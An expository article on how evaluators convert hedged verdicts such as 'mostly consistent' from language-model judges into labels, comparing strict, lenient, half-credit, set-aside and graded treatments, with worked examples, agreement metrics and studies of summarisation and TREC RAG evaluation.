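# Hedged verdicts from language-model judges: strict parsing and graded labels

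## Language-model judges, verdicts and parsers

A language-model judge is a large language model that assesses a text, often one written by another model. Researchers use judges to check whether an answer is correct, whether a cited passage supports a sentence, or whether a summary agrees with the article it condenses. The judge replies in words, but an evaluation needs numbers, so the evaluator needs a rule for converting the replies. A plain yes or no is easy to convert, but judges also return hedged verdicts such as "partially consistent" or "mostly consistent", and how the evaluator treats these can change a reported result by tens of percentage points.

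Language-model judges are now common in research on text generation. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), a survey of 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025, found them in more than 40% of the 2025 papers on dialogue generation. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite that survey for the claim that fewer than 8% of studies with a judge validate it against human judgement. This understates how common validation is, because the survey's 254 papers that compared a judge with people are under 8% of all 3,334 text-generation papers in its filtered sample, including those that used no judge. Among the 433 papers that had both a judge and human ratings, 59% compared the two, and the other 41% reported no comparison.

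### One summary, from prompt to label

In an invented example, a local newspaper reports that the town library reopened on Monday, fourteen months after a flood closed it, that repairs cost £3 million, and that the children's section has moved upstairs. A summarisation model turns this into five claims: the library reopened on Monday; the closure lasted fourteen months; a flood caused the closure; the repairs cost £5 million; the children's section is now upstairs. Four of the claims match the article, but the cost is wrong.

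An evaluator now pastes the article and the summary into a prompt for the judge. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) wrote an early prompt for this job in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*. The prompt asks whether the summary is consistent with the article, adds that "consistency means all information in the summary is supported by the article", and ends by requesting a yes or a no. Their wording is also a good definition of factual consistency. Because all the information must be supported, one unsupported claim in five makes a summary inconsistent, just as five in five would. The support must come from the article, so if the newspaper had misreported the cost and the summary happened to give the right figure, the summary would still be inconsistent.

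A verdict is the judgement a model returns, before any software processes it. Suppose the prompt asks for a yes or a no, and the verdict is "The summary is mostly consistent with the article." If the article supports four of the summary's five claims, this is a reasonable description, but it is neither a yes nor a no.

The parser is the rule or program that converts the judge's text into a label. Some evaluators simplify parsing by restricting what the judge can return. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, for instance, had their judges of question answering return true or false in JSON, a machine-readable format, so their parser only had to ignore differences in capitalisation. A parser that receives free text also needs a rule for hedged verdicts such as "mostly".

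Last, the evaluator compares the parser's label with the gold label, the reference label used to score the judge. Gold labels usually come from people who have read both texts. Under the definition above, the gold label for the library summary is "inconsistent", so the judge is right if the parser's output matches.

Gold labels can be wrong too. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied systems entered in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared evaluations. The systems used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they retrieved documents and wrote answers citing them. Human assessors and GPT-4o each judged whether the cited passages supported the sentences that cited them. An independent person then judged a sample of the cases where they disagreed. When the original assessor had not seen GPT-4o's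 label, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%.

### Five treatments of a hedge

Under strict parsing, the rule that Luo and colleagues adopted, the evaluator counts "mostly consistent" as a no. Versions of this rule are still in use. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes one from the 2026 round of the TREC evaluation of RAG systems, in which a model marks how far an answer supports each item on a list of expected content, and partial support scores zero.

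Parsing is lenient when it counts a hedged verdict as a yes. A judge's prompt can introduce similar leniency before the verdict is parsed. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the judge is instructed to label an answer "incorrect" only if it matches a listed wrong answer or directly contradicts the right one, so doubtful answers count as correct.

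Half credit scores a hedged verdict as 0.5. Thakur and colleagues weighted full, partial and no support as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the organisers kept those weights the following year, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) uses the same three values, with a judge that sorts answers about shipping rules into correct, partial and incorrect.

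An evaluator can also exclude the item from both the count of successes and the total. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) does this with multiple-choice answers that neither pattern matching nor a back-up judge can parse, instead of counting them as wrong. Those answers are unparseable rather than hedged, but the score is calculated the same way.

Finally, the evaluator can keep the hedge as its own grade in an ordered set of three or more labels. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked judges to grade sequences of software-tool calls at 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four aspects. A program computed a reference value between 0 and 1 for each aspect, and the judge's match score was 1 minus the distance between its grade and that value. When the reference is 1, a grade of 0.5 therefore earns a match score of 0.5, while a grade of 0 earns 0.

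To see the effect of this choice, suppose the library summary is one of ten from the same summarisation model. The gold labels mark eight as consistent and two, including the library summary, as inconsistent. The judge answers with a plain "yes" for the eight consistent summaries, a plain "no" for the other inconsistent one, and "mostly consistent" for the library summary.

| Treatment of the hedge | Summariser's score (share consistent) | Judge's accuracy (share matching gold) |
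|---|---|---|
| Count as no | 8/10 = 80% | 10/10 = 100% |
| Count as yes | 9/10 = 90% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Half credit | 8.5/10 = 85% | 9.5/10 = 95% |
| Set aside | 8/9 = 89% | 9/9 = 100% |
| Keep as a grade | 8 consistent, 1 mostly, 1 inconsistent | Needs gold labels with the same grades |

### The judge's accuracy and the system's score

The two right-hand columns measure different things. The judge's accuracy shows how far the evaluator can trust the judge, and computing it requires gold labels. The summariser's score is usually what the evaluator wanted to measure, and it is computed from the judge's labels alone, mostly on items that nobody has labelled by hand. Excluding the hedged verdict gives the judge perfect accuracy but raises the summariser's score to 89%, nine points above the true figure.

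The treatment of hedges affects the system's score much more when hedges are common. In one part of their study, Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o label 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage. It labelled 3,110 as full support, 2,421 as partial and 1,211 as none. The share of supported citations is then 46% if partial support counts as a no (strict parsing), 82% if it counts as a yes (lenient parsing), 64% if it gets half credit and 72% if the partial cases are dropped. Human assessors labelled the same pairs and used "partial" less often (1,652 times) and "none" much more often (2,338 times), which gives shares of 41%, 65%, 53% and 54%. GPT-4o's share is therefore about 5 points higher than the human assessors' under strict parsing and about 17 points higher under lenient parsing, although both comparisons use the same two sets of labels.

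Rankings can also shift, though the shift is small in the one available example. In *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) scored 45 entries by how many essential facts their answers contained, giving partial matches no credit in one score and half credit in the other. Based on human assessors' labels, the organisers' GPT-4o baseline ranked sixth under the strict score and fourth with half credit.

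A scoring rule can change a judge's apparent skill just as easily. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models notice that a document relies on a clause no longer in force. When any reported problem counted as a catch, qwen2.5:14b caught 62% of the faults and Gemma 76%. When the reply had to name the replaced clause and give the right reason, the rates for the same replies were 33% and 24%. Under the looser rule, the models also flagged many documents that had no problem, and a catch rate alone would not show these false alarms.

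A short formula connects the two numbers. Let θ be the true share of consistent summaries. Recall on consistent items is the share of truly consistent summaries that the judge labels correctly, and recall on inconsistent items is the same share for the inconsistent ones. The judge accepts most of the first group and wrongly lets through some of the second, so on average

share judged consistent = (recall on consistent × θ) + (1 − recall on inconsistent) × (1 − θ).

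Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge with a recall of 0.9 on good items and 0.7 on bad ones. If half the items are truly good, the judge reports 0.45 + 0.15, or 60%, as good. If 90% are good, it reports 84%. Its errors cancel only when the true share is 75%. An evaluator who knows both recalls can invert this calculation to recover the true share, which is one reason *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting both recalls, with confidence intervals, beside any raw judge score. The way an evaluator treats hedged verdicts changes both recalls, and therefore the system's score.

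The problem remains even when a judge is highly accurate. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a yes or no on each required element of 180 responses and was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts. It wrongly accepted elements more often than it wrongly rejected them, so on average it credited each response with 0.46 elements too many.

### Four measures of a judge

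*Order in the Evaluation Court* found that papers comparing judges with people mostly report correlations, which suit ratings on a scale. For labels such as "consistent" and "inconsistent", an evaluator can use accuracy, balanced accuracy, Cohen's kappa or macro-F1. The batch of ten shows how these four measures differ. If a lenient parser counts the verdict on the library summary as a yes, the judge is right on all eight consistent summaries and one of the two inconsistent ones.

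Accuracy is the simplest:

accuracy = correct labels / all labels = 9/10 = 0.90.

Its weakness is that a judge which answered yes to everything would still score 0.80 here, because most of the summaries are consistent. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the two classes equal weight whatever their size:

balanced accuracy = (recall on consistent + recall on inconsistent) / 2 = (8/8 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75.

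The judge that always answers yes gets a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as coin-flipping. Accuracy and balanced accuracy can rank judges differently. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a safety policy. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second has the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but the first has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75.

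Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Here the judge labels nine of the ten summaries consistent and the gold labels mark eight, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.26 = 0.62. The judge in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* agreed with one human rater about as often, on 90.2% of a sample, but its kappa was 0.814, which implies that chance agreement was only about 47%. Collot and colleagues argue against using kappa to choose judges, since a correction for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. Their argument seems right when the truth is known, but it is less persuasive when the gold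 label is one person's opinion, as in the disputed TREC cases.

Macro-F1 brings in precision, the share of items given a label that deserve it. For each label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The "consistent" label has precision 8/9 and recall 1, so its F1 is 0.94. The "inconsistent" label has precision 1 and recall 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. Macro-F1 is the mean of the two, 0.80. It gives the labels equal weight, but precision depends on how common each class is. On the safety data, macro-F1 ranks the second judge higher, 0.71 to 0.68, as plain accuracy does.

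Strict parsing of the same ten replies would put all four measures at 1.00, but only because the judge hedged on a summary that really was inconsistent. If the judge had rejected both inconsistent summaries outright and hedged on one of the eight good ones, lenient parsing would make no errors. Strict parsing would again give an accuracy of 0.90, with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. The lenient mistake lowered balanced accuracy far more because it was one error among two inconsistent summaries, rather than one among eight good ones.

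## What a judge may mean by "partially consistent"

The judge called the library summary "mostly consistent" because the article supports four of the summary's five claims. But a judge could return the same words for other reasons, and the right way to treat the verdict depends on the reason.

### One verdict, five meanings

The plainest meaning is that most of the summary is consistent. The judge has checked all five claims, found that the cost is wrong, and used "mostly" because the other four passed. Under Luo and colleagues' definition, this hedge should count as a no. Some evaluators instead want to know what share of the claims the article supports. They would do better to count the claims than to give half credit, which scores this summary 0.5 when four of five supported claims make 0.8.

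A judge may also output "partially consistent" when it is uncertain. Suppose it has only a scan of the newspaper, with a smudge over the cost. It can confirm four claims but cannot tell whether the fifth is right. Counting the verdict as a no could reject a consistent summary, so the evaluator should set the verdict aside and find a clean copy. If the aim is only to estimate how many summaries in a large batch are consistent, half credit can also work, provided that about half of the smudged cases are consistent. If nine in ten are, the right credit is 0.9.

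If the summary gives the correct cost but leaves out the flood, the article still supports every claim in it. A judge may nevertheless penalize the omission and answer "mostly consistent", mixing coverage with accuracy. The prompt was only about accuracy, so this hedge should count as a yes. An evaluator who cares about missing content can ask about it in a separate question.

Sometimes the question itself is vague. If the article puts the repairs at £2.96 million and the summary puts them at £3 million, the answer depends on whether rounding is acceptable, which Luo and colleagues' definition doesn't specify. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) calls a task vague when it does not clearly indicate where to draw the line, and ambiguous when it gives too little information to identify a single interpretation. Handling the verdict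 differently cannot make a vague question clear. The evaluator has to choose a rule and ask again, or keep such cases under a separate label until someone chooses a rule.

Finally, a judge may soften its verdicts out of habit, writing "largely consistent" even when all five claims are correct and it has found nothing wrong. That verdict should count as a yes. Judges do have habits in how they use a scale. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had models mark law-exam answers from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written justifications were coherent legal analyses. A 7.5 from that judge is weak evidence that the answer deserved 7.5 rather than 6 or 9.

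Strict parsing therefore gives the right label when the judge has found a wrong claim, but the wrong label when the judge has only noted an omission or used cautious wording. We can't tell which of these happened from the word "mostly".

### Replies that resemble a hedge

An abstention is a refusal to give a verdict, as in "I cannot determine this from the article". It is similar to a hedge of uncertainty but favours neither answer. An evaluator who merges the two loses the information that "mostly consistent" leans towards yes.

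Ties arise in a different task, in which the judge compares two texts and picks the better one. Two summaries with the same wrong cost would tie, and so would two perfect ones, so a tie can't be placed on a scale from inconsistent to consistent. Unreadable output, such as a reply that breaks off before its verdict, carries no information about the summary, so it makes sense to run the judge again.

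A hedge in the text being judged is easy to confuse with a hedged verdict. If the summary says the repairs "reportedly" cost £5 million, the hedge is the summariser's, and the judge should still return a plain no. But a summariser's hedging can affect the verdict. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took 2,000 answers to factual questions and had GPT-4o add phrases such as "I'm not sure" without changing the facts. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form but only 48% with expressions of doubt. For the larger Llama-3-70B, acceptance fell from 95% to 92%, and human judges ignored the phrasing. All five models tested as judges are now old, and the larger ones were less sensitive to phrasing, so current judges may well do better. An evaluator comparing a cautious summariser with a confident one should still check whether hedging affects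 the verdicts.

### Hard cases

Suppose the article also says that the flood ruined half of the library's 40,000 books, and the summary says that it ruined the library's 40,000 books. Omitting "half of" makes the claim false, although omissions normally leave a summary consistent. A judge might call the claim half right because half the books were lost, but the article does not support a loss of 40,000. The verdict should be no, and any hedge would understate the error.

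A claim that is true on only one reading is a harder case. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries by hand and gave doubtful sentences two classes of their own. In one source document, a planned chemical plant provoked a backlash in 2007, and the local government then moved it elsewhere. According to the summary, the plant left Xiamen "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this sentence if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. Ding and colleagues label the sentence "Ambiguous" and record the verdict for each reading. If a judge answered "partially consistent" here, it would not be reporting what proportion of the sentence is supported, or that it lacked knowledge, since it might correctly identify both readings.

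The source can also be ambiguous. In another of their examples, a news report gives Turkey's position that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changes this to "Syrian airspace". Whether that contradicts the report depends on what "its" refers to. The annotators of an earlier dataset had all labelled the summary sentence "Unwanted", so unanimous gold labels do not prove that an item has only one defensible answer.

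Under 1% of sentences had double readings, while about 9% were what Ding and colleagues call "Out-Dependent", meaning that they follow from the document only with outside knowledge. For example, a golf report mentions that Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket in 1963, and the summary credits him with winning the Masters. Anyone who knows golf will accept this, but a strict reader will notice that the passage doesn't mention the Masters. An evaluator can settle such cases in advance by stating in the prompt whether outside knowledge counts.

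Judges cannot be relied on to flag doubtful cases. Even with the definitions in the prompt, all the models that Ding and colleagues tested this way had low recall on both doubtful classes, and they mostly labelled the Out-Dependent sentences as faithful. A doubtful case can therefore receive a plain yes as easily as a hedged verdict.

In one example from the law exam, the graders disagreed about whether an answer was close enough. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the same 15 essay answers to 26 models and three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council, along with the official answers and marking regulation. Under the regulation, the mark depends on both whether the final answer matches the official one and how good the reasoning is.

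One question, about a partnership that sold grilled chicken, asked whom a supplier could pursue for payment. Two examiners judged one candidate's conclusion wrong but the reasoning good, and gave the answer 4 and 3. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the conclusion close enough to the official one but the reasoning only somewhat acceptable, and each gave 4. GPT-5.4 Pro also accepted the conclusion and gave 5.5, while the third examiner gave 0. Comparing only the marks would therefore count one examiner and two models as agreeing on a middling 4, although they disagreed about whether the conclusion was correct.

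On another question, a candidate reached the right conclusions without citing the section of the law that the official answer treats as decisive. The examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, and the three models gave between 5.5 and 6. The examiners and models all identified the omission, but the regulation has no rule on whether it makes the reasoning "unusable" (0 to 1) or leaves it "good" (7 to 8). The examiners' average is 5.3, close to the models' marks, so an evaluator who averaged the gold labels would conclude that the models' marks were about right, even though no examiner thought the answer was middling.

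Three of the 15 answers had this problem, and they account for most of the disagreement among the examiners. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The examiners' alpha was 0.36 on all 15 answers and 0.73 without those three, while the three leading models had alphas of 0.77 and 0.79. Of the 26 models, 22 marked the disputed answers roughly as the two lenient examiners did, and none consistently agreed with the strict examiner. The figures are imprecise because there were only 15 answers (the 95% interval for the examiners' 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71), and only one examiner took the strict reading. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement among models as evidence that a question has one right answer.

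### When more than one rating is defensible

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) formalize this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They use "rating indeterminacy" to mean that a rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating. Most evaluations use forced choice, where each rater must pick a single option. The alternative is a response set, where the rater selects every option that could reasonably apply, so someone unsure about rounding could tick both yes and no.

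Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information. Suppose 100 people rate the summary that rounds £2.96 million to £3 million, and 60 answer yes and 40 no. Perhaps 60 people accept only yes and 40 accept only no. Or perhaps 45 accept only yes, 25 accept only no, and 30 accept either and split evenly when they have to choose. That also gives 45 + 15 = 60 votes for yes, but 75 people find yes reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, an evaluator can recover the response sets from forced answers only if the task has an option for every possible response set. For a yes/no question, this means adding a "maybe" and instructing raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

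The loss matters for choosing a judge, because models and people may resolve the same doubt differently. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including factual consistency, relevance and toxicity. The judges that agreed best with people under forced choice performed up to 31% worse at practical jobs, such as filtering content, than judges picked using response sets. In an earlier version of the experiment, with eight models, Mistral Small ranked first as a judge of toxicity when the comparison used response sets, but second from last under forced choice.

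The human side of this experiment is partly hypothetical, because the datasets held only people's forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often a person who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and they tried a range of values. For the models, they could estimate this rate directly by prompting each model both ways. On the fluency of summaries, the rate ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. There is therefore good evidence that judges differ in how they resolve doubt, but the size of the resulting error depends on how people behave. An evaluator can estimate that behavior with a small sample. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to choose judges almost as well as complete response sets did.

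*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a broader objection to forced labels, arguing that forcing a verdict on an indeterminate case leaves the interpretive choice to the model and then makes the label look as if it followed directly from the rubric. The argument is strongest for terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which mean different things in different political traditions. It is weaker for factual consistency, where adding a sentence to the prompt can often resolve the ambiguity, as with rounding.

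Luo and colleagues define "maybe" much more narrowly than people ordinarily use "partially". Under their definition, the library summary with the wrong cost should get a "no" rather than a "maybe", because nobody could reasonably call it consistent.

### Stated confidence and decisions

If a hedge expresses uncertainty, an evaluator might hope that the judge has already weighed the risk of being wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, though their models answered questions rather than judged texts. Ten models stated their confidence and could either answer or abstain. The prompt gave the scoring rule: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 100 across runs.

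A model whose confidence is c can expect c − (1 − c)λ points from answering. That is at least zero, and so at least as good as abstaining, when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer if it is at least 50% confident. At 10 it needs 91%, and at 100 it needs 99%.

As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but they also kept answering almost everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, the share of their decisions that matched the rule above at penalties of 10 or more ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

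When Wang and colleagues applied the rule afterwards to each model's stated confidence, every model's score on that exam improved. GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to −0.004, on a scale that divides the points by 1 + λ. But all ten models still finished below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% on the exam and typically differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points, compared with only 6 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

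Judging a short summary against its article is usually easier than answering questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so a judge's confidence may be more reliable on that task. But it seems unwise to tell a judge that false approvals are harmful and rely on it to become stricter. It is safer to ask the judge for a numerical confidence, check those numbers against gold labels from the same kind of task, and apply the cut-off outside the model.

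### One middle label for degree and uncertainty

Two judges can both answer "partially consistent" for different reasons. One may be certain that four of five claims are right and the fifth is wrong, while the other is certain that four are right but gives the fifth an even chance. The correct score for each depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| What the judge believes | Chance that the whole summary is consistent | Expected share of claims supported |
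|---|---|---|
| Four claims right, one wrong | 0 | 0.80 |
| Four claims right, one with an even chance | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Half credit gives 0.5 in every case and is right in only one of the four cells. No other fixed value would do better, so a single middle label cannot represent both meanings if the evaluator converts it to a score.

It can serve both if the only consequence is that a person takes another look. Ding and colleagues ranked all their classes by faithfulness, with Ambiguous just above Fabricated and Out-Dependent higher up, and tested an evaluator that trusts only sentences the model places above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off steadily reduced the share of unfaithful sentences among those trusted. With GPT-5 and access to retrieved web pages, the evaluator could keep over 60% of the sentences, of which under 4% were unfaithful. One scale was enough to decide which sentences needed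 review, even though it combined quite different kinds of doubt.

A scoring prompt has to ask about degree and uncertainty separately. It could have the judge list the claims, mark each one as supported, contradicted or absent from the article, quote the passage it relied on, and give the probability that the mark is correct. To cover the remaining meanings of "partially consistent", it could also ask whether a different reading of the claim or outside knowledge would change the mark, and whether the summary leaves out anything important. For the library summary, a good reply would mark four claims as supported and one as contradicted, quote the article's £3 million figure as evidence of the contradiction, and give each mark a high probability. The evaluator could then calculate whichever score was needed, and the judge would not need to say "mostly".

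Such a prompt would not remove every problem, since the models that Ding and colleagues tested missed most of the doubtful sentences even when given definitions of what to look for. An evaluator also can't expect a judge to report its own tendency to soften verdicts, but can measure it by giving the judge summaries that people have already confirmed to be fully consistent and counting how often it hedges.

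## The strict rule and the argument for it

Luo and colleagues counted only a firm judgement, such as "the summary is consistent with the article", as consistent. They stated this strict rule in one sentence of their methods and gave no reason for it. The most natural reason is the definition of consistency, but the rule also fits the way people labelled the test data and can protect against missed errors.

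### ChatGPT as a judge in 2023

Luo and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT, as the judge. They tested it on a benchmark that Laban, Schnabel and colleagues introduced in *SummaC* (2021). The benchmark combines six datasets of news summaries that people had checked against the original articles, with 5,212 summaries in the test sets. They sent the model each summary in a separate request, so earlier answers could not affect later ones.

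One prompt asked directly for a yes or a no, and the other told the model to explain its reasoning step by step before answering. Luo and colleagues also tried prompts with worked examples, but the results varied with the number, order and labels of the examples, so they left such prompts for later work. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, beside the best result of any earlier method on each dataset.

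| Dataset | Yes/no prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 63.3 | 74.3 | 70.4 |
| XSumFaith | 64.7 | 63.1 | 66.4 |
| Polytope | 56.9 | 61.4 | 70.3 |
| FactCC | 74.7 | 79.5 | 89.5 |
| SummEval | 76.5 | 83.3 | 81.7 |
| FRANK | 80.9 | 82.6 | 82.1 |

Asking for reasoning helped on every dataset except XSumFaith. With it, ChatGPT beat all the earlier methods on three datasets, though by only half a point on FRANK. It averaged 74.0% over the six datasets, up from 69.5% with the direct prompt. The best earlier method, a lightweight system that Laban and colleagues had built for the task, averaged 74.4%. Most of the earlier methods had the advantage of producing scores, for which researchers used validation data to pick a separate cut-off for each dataset, whereas ChatGPT's cut-off was always the strict rule.

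The two recalls were very uneven. With the step-by-step prompt, the judge accepted more than 95% of the consistent summaries in every dataset except XSumFaith, but it also let many inconsistent ones through. Luo and colleagues show the second recall only in a chart, but the table sets a ceiling on it. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two recalls, so if the first is above 95%,

recall on inconsistent items < 2 × balanced accuracy − 95%.

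That means the judge caught at most 72% of the inconsistent summaries on SummEval, 70% on FRANK, 64% on FactCC, 54% on CoGenSumm and 28% on Polytope. On Polytope it missed at least 72% of them, even though every hedge counted as a rejection.

Strict parsing counts a hedge on a consistent summary as an error, so these figures imply that the judge hedged on fewer than 5% of the consistent summaries in those five datasets. The judge must have given an unqualified yes to every inconsistent summary it missed, so no treatment of hedges could have caught those. Luo and colleagues do not report how many hedged verdicts they received or what a lenient count would have given, so the effect of the rule on their results is unknown.

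One of the missed errors was in a summary of an article about Radio Rentals, an Australian company. The article reported that half of the company's income came from people on welfare payments, and the summary dropped the words "half of". ChatGPT called the summary consistent when it judged it alone. But when Luo and colleagues showed it the same sentence beside a correct version, it picked the correct one and pointed out the missing proportion. Over 373 such pairs, it chose the consistent sentence 85.2% of the time, slightly more often than people did in an earlier study (83.9%). The model could evidently detect differences that it did not report when it judged one summary at a time.

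Luo and colleagues suspect that overlapping wording misled the judge. Most of the summaries copy sentences from the article almost word for word, so an inconsistent one may differ from its source by a word or two. The XSumFaith summaries are more freely worded, and there the judge leaned towards "inconsistent" instead.

Not every later model has done better on this benchmark. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three open models on SummaC and reports balanced accuracy of 59.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 69.8% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 79.4% for Qwen3-32B. The models' answers also varied when they were given the same prompt three times, with a Krippendorff's alpha between runs of 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for the DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Qwen. Much stronger models now exist, but an evaluator using a small open model as a judge can expect some hedges to disappear,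 or new ones to appear, on a second run.

### Ratings from 1 to 10

Luo and colleagues took the hedges as a sign that ChatGPT was aware of degrees of inconsistency, so they added a second task in which the model scored each summary from 1 (totally inconsistent) to 10 (fully consistent).

The new prompt defined consistency more loosely, as "how much information included in the summary is present in the source article", and only a score of 10 required full support. A judge could therefore find a summary inconsistent in the first task and give it an 8 in the second without assessing any claim differently.

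They compared the marks with human scores on the original versions of two datasets. For the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, the human score was the average of three experts' ratings from 1 to 5. For the 2,250 in FRANK, it was a value from 0 to 1 calculated from yes/no labels on each sentence. Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.49 on SummEval and 0.70 on FRANK. The best of the earlier methods in the comparison reached 0.32 and 0.20.

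The ratings did contain information about degree, but both results are weaker than they look. On SummEval, the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.35, against 0.34 for the best earlier method. On FRANK it was 0.69, but FRANK mixes summaries from two news collections, and the Pearson correlation fell from 0.70 for the combined set to 0.50 and 0.34 within the individual collections. Summaries from one collection, XSum, contain far more errors, so part of the 0.70 can come from a judge simply giving XSum summaries lower marks.

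### The argument from definition

The simplest argument for strict parsing follows from the definition of consistency. A summary is consistent only if the article supports every claim in it. "Mostly consistent" means that at least one claim is unsupported. The answer therefore implies that the summary is not consistent, and a parser that records a no preserves the meaning of the judge's answer.

The first premise is a widely shared definition of consistency. *SummEval* (2020), which introduced the dataset of that name, defines a consistent summary as one containing only statements that the source entails. *TRUE* (2022), which brought 11 datasets into one format, requires all the factual information in a text to agree with its source, and excludes true facts that come from elsewhere. *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), which covers summaries of interviews and council meetings,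 counts a summary as consistent only if every sentence is. An evaluator could choose a looser definition, but would then need different gold labels.

The second premise, about how people and models use words, is less secure. It holds in ordinary speech, where someone who says that the eggs in a box are mostly intact has told you that at least one is broken. Some rating guides use "mostly" in nearly the same way. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a "mostly accurate" summary gets 3 out of 5 for faithfulness and contains one or two imprecise or weakly supported statements.

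However, an imprecise statement can still be supported. On the scale in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), a summary gets 4 out of 5 if nearly all its claims have support and its worst fault is a minor imprecision rather than a factual error. One clear error lowers the score to 3. The library summary with the wrong cost would therefore get a 3, and a summary that rounded £2.96 million to £3 million would probably get a 4. A judge might call either summary "mostly consistent", even though only the first contains a clear error.

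Luo and colleagues' own paper contains a sharper counterexample, from the rating task. The article was about Paul Merson, a football pundit, and Andros Townsend, an England player. The one-sentence summary said that Merson was unhappy about Townsend's call-up to the England squad. Three experts had each rated the summary 5 out of 5 for consistency, but ChatGPT rated it 1 out of 10. Its explanation cited the omission of the background to the dispute and of Merson's later admission that he had been wrong, but no error in the claim itself.

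SummEval's guidelines have a separate rating, relevance, for whether a summary selects the important content, so the omissions should not have affected this mark. If ChatGPT had expressed the same complaint as a hedged verdict, strict parsing would have rejected a summary that all three experts accepted.

People make this mistake too. Tang and colleagues employed professional linguistic annotators, who sometimes marked a sentence as inconsistent because the summary was incomplete or strayed from its topic. The annotators had to explain each such label in writing, so the researchers could read the explanations and remove labels given for the wrong reason. An evaluator could do the same with hedged verdicts, keeping a "no" only where the judge names a claim that the article does not support.

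This works only if the judge's explanations are reliable, and those of the early judges often were not. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) had annotators check more than 3,600 explanations from 16 models, all from cases where the model had correctly called a summary inconsistent. Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard identified the actual error in more than half of their cases. In a smaller check of 20 explanations per model, Tang and colleagues found 80% correct for GPT-4 and 50% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Strict parsing hides this problem. If a judge hedges because of an omission, and the summary also contains an unrelated error that the judge missed, the parser's "no" matches the gold label and the judge gets full credit.

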